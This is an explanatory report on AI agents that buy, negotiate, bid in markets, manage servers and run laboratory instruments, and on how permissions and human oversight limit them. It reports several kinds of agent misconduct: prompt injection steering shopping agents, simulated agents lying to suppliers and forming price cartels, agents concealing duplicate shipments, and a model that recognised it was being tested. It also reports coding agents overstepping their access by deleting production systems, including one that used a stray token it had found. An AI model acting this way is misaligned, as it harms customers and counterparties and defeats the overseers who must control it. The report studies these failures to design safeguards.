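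Some businesses in the experiment made false claims in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, text written so that a model will mistake it for instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected all payments to the dishonest business.

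These models are more than a year old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. A good score on such a test also offers limited protection, because a dishonest seller can keep rewording a description until one version works, whereas the researchers used a fixed set of tricks.

### Bargaining over terms

Some large companies already automate negotiations with suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar services. Having staff negotiate each of these contracts would cost too much. This shows that large buyers trust agents with small contracts, but it doesn't show whether the agents get good terms.

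Liang and Xu tested nine language models in 9,840 negotiations, without the approval rules and cost checks that commercial products add. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Only the buyer knows whether demand *D* will be around 80 units or around 40. Their expected profits are

π(buyer) = 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

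π(seller) = *T* − 30*q*

where E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. Suppose a buyer with demand of about 40 accepts 80 units for 3,000. It takes in about 2,400 and loses 600. The seller makes 600, all of it at the buyer's expense.

Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money. In negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract 19.2% of the time. The figure was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A short program that calculates the profit before the agent accepts would have caught every case, because the experiment supplied all the costs. A company would need accurate data on its own costs for the same check to work.

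Among models from the same developer, the stronger one usually got a better deal. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the joint profit, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%. Strength predicted results poorly when the models came from different developers. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to the other two leading models, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. A company choosing an agent should therefore test it in the role it will play, against models from several developers.

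The terms depended most on how much value a deal lost with each round of delay, which was set by a number in each agent's instructions. This number accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's settings could explain. But each agent knew the other's number. Real companies rarely reveal how long they can wait, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

Many negotiations cover several terms at once, and agents handle these less well. Suppose the caterer cares most about delivery by Friday and the seller cares most about early payment. A good negotiator for the caterer would offer early payment in return for Friday delivery. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but often conceded it without getting anything of value in return. The opening offers largely determined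 the final terms. Companies could reduce such losses by stating in the mandate what the agent may concede and what it must ask for in exchange.

### When one side has a better agent

Project Deal measured the advantage of a stronger model in trades of real belongings. Anthropic gave each participating employee $100 and ran the market four times, with nobody approving individual deals. The employees exchanged goods on the basis of only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest.

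For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. The estimates may be somewhat high because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. This is compatible with Liang and Xu's result, because "negotiate hard" gives a model much less information than a precise cost of delay does.

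People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. A company could check its agent's performance more directly by having a second model negotiate a sample of similar purchases and comparing the prices.

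### Agents that lie to suppliers

A stronger agent may also get better terms by deceiving the other side. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. All three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices that were each about a fifth lower than the model had actually paid. In another run, after a supplier refused its request for a discount, it told a competitor that it was currently paying the prices it had requested, and the competitor matched them.

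Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose, which excludes ordinary memory errors. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance, $15,515, so lying was not necessary for success.

These agents may behave differently with real suppliers. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relayed Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected that its trading partners were fake. A model that believes this might lie more because it thinks nobody can be harmed, or less because it expects to be graded.

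### Payment and delivery

A good agreement can still fail if the payment goes to the wrong place. In early 2025, an agent running a small shop in Anthropic's office invented an account on the payment service Venmo, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. Customers can't pay through an account that doesn't exist, and if the invented name belongs to someone else, that person gets the money.

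Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent did better in the second phase, when newer models replaced the old one and a second agent acted as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds, which give up the whole sale, tripled. The manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. They were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

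A checklist helped the agent more than the manager did. Anthropic used it to make the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made its quotes higher but more realistic. The agent also could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase.

Delivery gives either side another chance to cheat. In Andon Labs' simulation, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Many companies already compare the order, the delivery note and the invoice before they pay. This protects a buyer from paying for missing goods, but a supplier needs its own shipping records to discover that it sent something twice.

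### Explicit and tacit collusion

Sellers can also harm buyers through explicit collusion, in which they agree to keep prices high. In Andon Labs' simulation, where rivals could email one another, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other agents. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. The later Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, so a new model can behave very differently from its predecessor.

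Agents don't always keep their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Agents that negotiate by email leave messages that an investigator can find, even if they break the agreement.

Tacit collusion leaves no such evidence. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) defines it as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate without an explicit agreement to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. Suppose two sellers each earn $10,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15,000 that day. The other then cuts its price too, and both earn $6,000 a day. The first seller gains $5,000 once but earns $4,000 less on every later day, so by the second day of low prices it has lost more than it gained.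 Sellers that have learned this from experience may keep prices high without communicating.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating with each other. This could plausibly happen in electricity markets because a few companies often compete in the same auction repeatedly.

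### Battery bidding in Australia

In Australia's National Electricity Market, companies submit offers to the market operator at the start of the day and can change them later, which traders call rebidding. Declan Kelly writes in RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms* that every large battery uses bidding software for this. The software forecasts prices, plans when to charge and discharge, turns the plan into bids and carries out the operator's instructions. It also has to stay within limits on how often the battery may be charged and keep a required amount of energy in reserve.

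Suppose electricity sells for $200 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at 5 p.m. The software estimates a 30% chance that the price will reach $1,000 at 7 p.m. and a 70% chance that it will be $100. The expected price at 7 p.m. is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100 = $370 per MWh, so the battery holds its energy. If a new wind forecast cuts the chance of the $1,000 price to 5%, the expected price falls to $145, and the software rebids to sell at once. Good timing is valuable, and Kelly puts the average income of a 100 MW battery in 2024 at $15 million.

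The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, was mainly concerned that bidding algorithms might learn to collude as more companies use AI. The Nelson review, an expert panel's study of the market, shared this concern and added that frequent rebidding makes it harder to check whether companies follow the rebidding rules. It recommended that the market's governing bodies and the competition regulator develop rule changes to stop algorithmic bidding from distorting prices and forecasts. Both the AEMC and the review considered a complete ban on bidding algorithms unattractive because of their potential benefits.

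Kelly thinks tacit collusion is unlikely in this market, partly because battery owners have different aims and can impose their own strategies on the software. Some batteries belong to companies that also sell electricity to households, while others operate under long-term contracts or provide services to the grid. A retailer that buys much of its power at the market price may gain when the price falls, so it has little reason to help keep prices high. Owners' different aims would matter less if most of them left the software on its default settings.

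Kelly also argues, less convincingly, that collusion will be undermined because a battery can profit by departing from the strategy the others follow. The seller in the example above could also make an extra $5,000 by undercutting its rivals, but retaliation deterred it. The important question is therefore whether rivals' software would retaliate.

Kelly also argues that bidding software lets new owners compete with the large generators that have long dominated the market. When the market opened, a company needed a team of traders to bid well, which kept small firms out. The software costs much less than a team. More competitors usually make collusion harder, so strict limits on the software could protect the companies with the most power to raise prices.

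### Why high profits do not prove collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated four generators on a small grid to test whether bidding software could learn to collude. The software used reinforcement learning and contained no language model. After each round, it received its own generator's output and profit and the prices across the grid, but not its rivals' bids. Nobody instructed it to collude. The researchers created 18 markets by varying demand, how much the generators' costs differed and whether power lines limited the flow of electricity. They trained the software for 100,000 rounds in each market.

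Prices were well above the competitive level in the markets with limited transmission capacity, but a generator there can charge a high price without colluding. Suppose a town uses 100 MW and the line into it carries only 60 MW. The town's only generator has to supply the other 40 MW, whatever price it sets. Because high profits could come from this local market power or from collusion, the researchers applied three further tests to three suspicious markets.

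The researchers first forced one generator to bid for the largest immediate profit and watched how its rivals responded. In the two markets with low demand, rivals cut their bids, which reduced the defector's profit, and later raised them again. In the third, which had medium demand, rivals did not clearly retaliate and the defector kept its gain.

For the next test, the researchers retrained the software with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. If the threat of retaliation had kept prices high, they should then have fallen. Prices did not fall consistently, which suggests that limited line capacity explained much of their height. Retaliation did disappear in the low-demand markets, and the researchers count this as evidence of collusion. This result adds less than the first test, however, because software with so little memory of a rival's defection has little ability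 to punish it.

The last test started from the bids the software had learned and let each generator in turn choose its most profitable response to the others. In the low-demand markets, the first generators to change their bids initially gained, but profits generally ended up lower than before. The learned bids had therefore been more profitable than open competition, as expected under collusion. The medium-demand market did not show this pattern.

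Two of the three markets were therefore consistent with tacit collusion, and the third was better explained by market power. The researchers picked the most suspicious cases, so the results don't estimate how often collusion occurs. Demand and costs never changed within a market, which makes coordination easier to learn. During training, the part of the software that evaluated bids could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not share.

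All four generators also had the same aim of maximising their own profit, so the experiment does not test Kelly's argument about mixed aims. It does suggest how a regulator could investigate collusion. A regulator can't distinguish collusion from market power using market prices alone, but with a copy of the bidding software it could force a defection in a simulation and see whether the other bidders retaliate. Financial regulators already require some testing of trading algorithms, which a later section covers.

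### What a signed mandate can prevent

Payment protocols for agents address the narrower problem of proving what the customer authorised. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records the customer's authority in cryptographically signed "mandates". More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop the protocol.

The customer's device signs a mandate by combining the mandate's text with a private key, a secret number that only the customer should control. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the text has not changed since. If someone alters the caterer's limit from $1,000 to $10,000, the check fails. Identity protocols can similarly use signatures to show which company or agent sent a message.

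The table shows how this applies to the failures described above, assuming that the customer signs the limits in advance and the payment system enforces them.

| Failure | Does a signed mandate prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its budget | Yes |
| The agent pays an account it invented | Only if the system also verifies who owns the account |
| The agent buys something its owner already has | No, unless the mandate excludes it |
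| The agent believes a seller's false claims | No, because a dishonest seller can have a verified identity |
| The agent takes the first offer or concedes too much | No, if the price is within the limit |
| The agent lies to a supplier | No |
| Sellers keep prices high | No |
| Goods are missing or arrive twice | No, but the signed record may help to settle the dispute |

A customer could instead sign only after seeing the exact goods, seller and price. The customer might then catch the snowboard and perhaps a poor price, but someone would have to read every order. This would also slow the agent down, which matters most for the small, frequent purchases that companies want to automate. Either kind of signature shows what the customer authorised, but the law determines whether the resulting contract binds them, which a later section covers.

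## How should an agent's permissions be limited?

A spending limit in a signed mandate works because the payment system rejects anything above it. Agents that manage servers or instruments likewise need limits enforced by every system they can reach. The best-documented failures happened in live computer systems (a cloud service, a small company's database and a shopping website), not in physical plants. But laboratories and control rooms also give agents access through accounts, passwords and software commands, so the same mistakes could happen there.

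### Three failures in live systems

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment (the computing resources and settings it ran on), causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays this account from the *Financial Times*, which spoke to four people familiar with the events.

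Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. According to the newspaper, however, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

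The two accounts are largely compatible. An overly broad role is dangerous whoever holds it, but more so when the holder works fast and picks its own methods. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The two sides still disagree about a second incident. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

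PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, which works like a password, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

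Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company did offer narrower tokens. However, Railway's design made it easy to create a token with access to the whole account. The narrower tokens cover a single workspace or project but don't necessarily limit what can be done there, so a token for one project might still be able to delete that project's data.

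Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds. But it deleted a volume at once if the command came through its API, the interface for software, which an agent was most likely to use. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did.

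Railway also stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so Crane could restore only a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

In the third case, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, partly because of an Amazon AI tool, and NDTV cites internal figures of about 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, the site lost 6.3 million orders after someone made a change without following a formal procedure.

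Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. The *Financial Times* saw an earlier version of a meeting document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting, so it isn't clear how often AI contributed. Even in the incident that Amazon acknowledges, narrower permissions for the tool would not have helped, because the tool only gave advice and the engineer had the power to make the change.

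| Incident | Permission | Missing check | Obstacle to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's role, broader than intended | A second person's approval | The old environment no longer existed |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole account | Any confirmation or delay for deletions by software | Backups were in the deleted volume, and the customer couldn't see other copies |
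| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | An engineer's power to make a change with wide effects | A comparison of the advice with current information, and a limit on how far one change could spread | Correcting the error did not bring back lost orders |

### Four design rules

An agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. A separate account lets a company give the agent less access than the engineer who uses it. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends this approach, along with a separate record of each agent's actions.

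A narrow account is not enough if the agent can find other credentials. Its effective permissions are

*P*(effective) = *P*(*c*₁) ∪ *P*(*c*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*c*ₙ)

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are all the credentials within its reach, *P*(*c*) is the set of actions that a credential allows, and ∪ combines the sets. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, but one forgotten token gave it access to everything in the account. Removing stray tokens can therefore matter more than narrowing the one the agent is supposed to use.

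Railway now steers agents towards a connection that uses short-lived tokens, keeps them off the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools. This set rules out other commands, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't go rogue through the connection is too strong.

Companies should also not mistake a written instruction for an enforced limit. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both warned the agent against destructive actions. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane as writing, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." An instruction makes an action less likely, while an access check blocks it however the model interprets its task. If an instruction works 999 times out of 1,000, and deletion looks like a convenient fix on 5,000 occasions, about five deletions will still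 go ahead.

Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything when asked. The command is better evidence, and it shows that the rules did not prevent the deletion.

A destructive action needs a separate check that the agent can't complete itself. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. But an agent could type the name, and it could approve the deletion by email if it had access to the mailbox.

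A delay is often more practical because nobody has to make an immediate judgement. Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting anything. Crane alerted the company's chief executive within ten minutes, so this delay would have saved the database. It would not help if nobody noticed the deletion within 48 hours.

Some laboratory actions can include a delay too. A robot could move unwanted samples to a holding rack for two days before anyone discards them. But nobody can postpone the effect of adding acid to a flask, so the check has to happen before the acid is added. A program can make that check if engineers can state the rule precisely. Otherwise a person has to make it. The next section examines how carefully people review such requests.

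The incidents on Amazon's shopping site also suggest limiting how much one change can affect. If Amazon had first applied the faulty change of 2 March to 1% of its customers, and losses were proportional, it would have lost about 1,200 orders, instead of 120,000, before anyone extended the change to the rest. This limit would work whether a person, an agent or a person following an agent's advice made the mistake. A plant could similarly try a new setpoint on one reactor before using it on ten.

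Finally, backups should be outside the agent's reach, under credentials it can't obtain. A copy in the same volume as the original can restore a damaged table, but deleting the volume destroys both. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. A laboratory can back up its data and instrument settings, but it can't copy a specimen, so the nearest equivalent is to keep part of the specimen in a freezer that the robot can't open.

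### Bounded delegation in a Toronto laboratory

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory agent at the University of Toronto with limits of this kind. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and used a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which pushes a dissolved sample through a column to separate its components and then measures their masses. The researchers wanted to know which oxidant, and how much of it, would produce the most of an organic dye.

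The plate's 28 wells held six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls. The agent proposed this design and chemists reviewed it. People then prepared the plate by hand and stopped the reactions before the agent began measuring. Its remaining job was to choose the order of measurements, interpret the results and decide which wells to measure again.

Before a campaign, the agent drafts limits from the researcher's request. They cover the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the number of injections, the volume of each and the wells the agent may use. The researcher approves the draft once and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. The agent can then work within the limits without asking again, which is an example of bounded delegation. It can't approve its own campaign, delete records or change the history of its actions.

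Suppose the agent wants to measure well E4. Its request passes through four stages:

1. In the agent process, software around the language model checks that the request is complete, that the emergency stop is off and that the researcher has enabled execution. It also checks that the campaign allows E4, that injections remain and that the method is the approved one.
2. The backend, which manages the experiment's records, checks that the sample exists and belongs to a project this researcher can access. It creates a record marked "submitted" before the request enters the queue.
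3. The device service, on the computer that controls the instrument, reserves the instrument so that two sessions can't use it at once. It checks the method against its own list and makes sure that the queue has room and the instrument is in a suitable state.
4. The submission check reads the instrument's status immediately, to catch a run that failed to start.

The agent never sends a command straight to the instrument. If a check fails, the agent receives an error message explaining why. Otherwise, the instrument measures the sample and the device service uploads the result. Another program detects the new file and starts the agent's next turn.

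Two computers check the approved method, but as Liu and colleagues describe the system, only the agent process checks the number of injections. If the agent process had a fault, the device service could accept an extra injection because it would still look like a valid run. Counting injections in the device service as well would close this gap.

During the campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 requests.

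| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Device service |

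The software refused 10 of the agent's 41 attempts to submit a well, or roughly a quarter. It refused only 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls overall, but most of the 465 did not ask for an injection. Most of the refused requests would have wasted time or injections without damaging anything. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its number of injections, so the campaign didn't test whether those limits would hold.

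When the Toronto agent found that execution was off, it posted a request for the researcher to enable it. PocketOS's agent searched for another credential when it met an obstacle. The Toronto agent is instructed to treat a refusal as information and correct its request, and its designers gave it no other route to the instrument. The campaign can't show whether the instructions or the lack of another route explains why it asked.

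The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so the checks refused nothing for nearly all of the quiet period. A researcher may have been watching the screen without writing anything, so this may not have been unattended operation, which means running with nobody present or watching who could step in before harm occurs.

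A bad choice would also have wasted only some instrument time and a little of the sample, because the reactions had finished and each injection took 0.2 microlitres from a well that held more than a millilitre. A separate analysis of the same measurements in the manufacturer's software confirmed the clear result that potassium permanganate produced the most dye.

### A limit that changed without approval

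About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design.

The change did no harm. The researcher had the authority to ask for it, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the software enforces whatever number is in the record, so someone without authority, or another program, might be able to change the limit by editing the record. A better system would treat each amendment as a new approval, store the old and new values with the name of the person responsible, and refuse to run on a value without a named approver.

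The limit of 20 also excluded 11 single injections that the agent had submitted before the researcher approved the campaign. These were not improper, but they show that a limit on one route does not cap the total. Railway's 48-hour delay had the same weakness when it covered the website but not the API.

A generous limit on injections may also make an agent search less efficiently, as well as letting it use more of them. Liu and colleagues later ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent was allowed between 1 and 28 injections and received the stored result for each well it chose. With eight or more, it always identified the best well, which it typically reached at about its seventh injection. A random order would take 14.5 injections on average. When it had 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st injection. The researchers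 ran that simulation only once, so the delay may have been due to chance.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical campaign. It is designed to block new submissions but let an injection already in progress finish. That is reasonable for a harmless measurement that takes minutes, but it would be inadequate for a heater, which needs a command that brings it to a safe state.

### How Safe-SDL draws a boundary

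The Toronto checks decide whether a request may go ahead, but they do not calculate its physical effects. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a framework for self-driving laboratories that is meant to account for those effects. It starts from the premise that a command can be valid code and still be dangerous, for example if it adds a reactive chemical all at once.

The framework borrows the idea of an operational design domain from standards for self-driving cars. This is the set of conditions in which a system may operate, and it corresponds to an operating envelope. In mathematical form, it is

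*C* = {*x* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for every *i*}

Here *x* describes the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, positions and materials, and each *c*ᵢ expresses one limit. For the reactor in the first section, a maximum of 85 °C becomes *c*₁ = *T* − 85, which is positive only when the reactor is too hot. Other limits can forbid mixing incompatible chemicals or keep a robotic arm out of an area.

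Being within the limits now does not guarantee staying there. A reactor at 84 °C is inside the boundary, but if it is heating quickly, it may pass 85 °C before cooling takes effect. The framework therefore adds a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A common version of the rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a constant that engineers choose. With *h* = 85 − *T*, this means that the temperature may rise no faster than γ(85 − *T*). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the limit is 1 °C per minute at 75 °C, 0.1 °C per minute at 84 °C and zero at 85 °C. When an agent requests more heat than this allows, the controller substitutes the closest permitted command.

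The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the equipment and the reaction. If the reaction gives off heat that the model leaves out, the controller will allow too much heating. The cooling system must also be strong enough to carry out the correction. For a new reaction, a laboratory may not know in advance whether the model is accurate or the cooling is strong enough.

The framework also divides each operation into steps, much as a database handles a transaction. The system creates a request, records the current state, locks the equipment, simulates the action and checks the predicted result against the limits. If the prediction passes, the system carries out the action and confirms the result with sensors. If any step fails, it aborts and undoes what it can. Undoing works better for records than for chemicals, because a robot can't take back catalyst it has already dispensed. The Toronto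 system has similar steps for reserving the instrument and checking the request, but it does not simulate the chemistry.

In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts a dangerous temperature rise to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the agent changes its plan to add the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a real intervention, but the evidence is an illustrated timeline rather than an experimental record that readers could check.

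The rest of the evidence is indirect. Benchmarks in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards support putting limits outside the model, but they don't show that these particular limits work. Systems built by other teams show that parts of the design are practical. The paper leaves results from deployments to future versions.

*Safe-SDL* also suggests giving an agent more autonomy after it has operated without incidents, typically for hundreds of operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 300 independent operations without an incident are still compatible with a true incident rate of one in 100. That rate may be acceptable for spills of buffer solution, but not for explosions. For serious hazards, a laboratory would also need evidence that its protective equipment works when the agent is wrong, which a later section covers.

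### Safe for the equipment, wrong for the experiment

Limits on equipment and limits on an experiment protect different things. In the Toronto plate, permanganate produced the most dye at the highest amount tested, four equivalents (four molecules of oxidant per molecule of starting material). That took 40 microlitres of permanganate solution in a 200-microlitre reaction.

Liu and colleagues plan to let the agent choose new reactions as well as measurements. If they asked it to find the conditions that produce the most dye, it might reasonably try eight equivalents, because the best result was at the top of the range. It would use 80 microlitres of permanganate and less water, keeping the total at 200 microlitres. A liquid handler can dispense 80 microlitres as safely as 40, and the well would not overflow, so the request would be within every equipment limit. But the chemists reviewed a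 design that stopped at four equivalents, and nobody has assessed the stronger mixture. At Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, the researchers had agreed in advance that the agent could change the concentration for its rerun.

The existing checks would not solve this problem, since Liu and colleagues describe them as operational rather than chemical. The team suggests adding a hazard assessment before anyone approves a campaign's limits. Software could then enforce an approved range of 0.5 to 4 equivalents.

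The limits on an experiment change with its purpose, so they belong in the campaign record rather than in the equipment's driver. Business decisions need the same separation. The spending limit belongs in the purchasing software, and the responsible manager should set the limit on stock.

Some of these limits apply to a total, such as the amount of a reagent that an agent may use in a week. A driver that checks each command separately can't enforce such a limit, because each command may be within the limit on its own. Software has to keep a running count across every route the agent can use, and the agent must not be able to reset that count.

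## When does human approval work, and when does it fail?

Where software can't enforce a limit, a person can oversee the agent in one of three ways, which differ in what happens if that person does nothing.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Consents to an action that software is holding | The action doesn't happen |
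| Supervision with power to stop | Watches the agent work and interrupts it | The action continues |
| Review afterwards | Examines what the agent did, and corrects it where possible | The result stands |

Suppose an agent asks to raise a reactor's temperature from 80 to 84 °C because, it reports, the last batch was purer at the higher temperature. To judge the request rather than the agent's explanation of it, the operator needs evidence independent of the agent, such as the purity reading from the instrument. The operator also needs time to examine that evidence, the competence to know what four degrees would do to the batch, and the authority to refuse even if the batch is late. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* proposes much the same test for any promise that a person will stay involved.

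The other two forms have the same requirements but differ in how much time the person has. A supervisor has to act before harm occurs, while a reviewer can take longer but needs records that the agent could not alter and an action that someone can still reverse.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough, so the operator must do the rest, including taking over when the automation fails.

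Operators lose the skill to take over from automation through lack of practice. Someone who adjusts a process by hand every day learns how it responds, but after years of watching a computer do it, they are a beginner again. They also have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

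A person taking over also has to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to an alarm gets no such preparation.

Monitoring a system is difficult too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working.

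Good control can also hide a fault. If the reactor's insulation deteriorates, the controller from the first section supplies more power to hold 80 °C. The operator sees a normal temperature until the heater is at full power and can't make up for any further heat loss. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that operators need regular practice, either on the plant or in a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Simulators can only cover faults that someone has thought of.

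### The alarms that went quiet in Ohio

The failure that Bainbridge had described happened at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, on 14 August 2003. The sequence below, in local time, comes from the official inquiry's final report (US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, without any warning to the operators |
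| 14:32 | A neighbouring company calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarms fails, and the system pages computer support staff |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line sags into a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Support staff finish restarting the main server but don't check with the operators that the alarms work |
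| 15:32 | A second line disconnects after touching a tree |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 15:42 | An operator tells support staff that the computers don't seem to be updating |
| 16:05 | A fourth line disconnects, which starts the uncontrollable cascade |
| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over, and about 50 million people are affected |

The operators took 88 minutes to recognise that something was wrong with their computers, which left about 24 minutes before the fourth line disconnected. The investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout.

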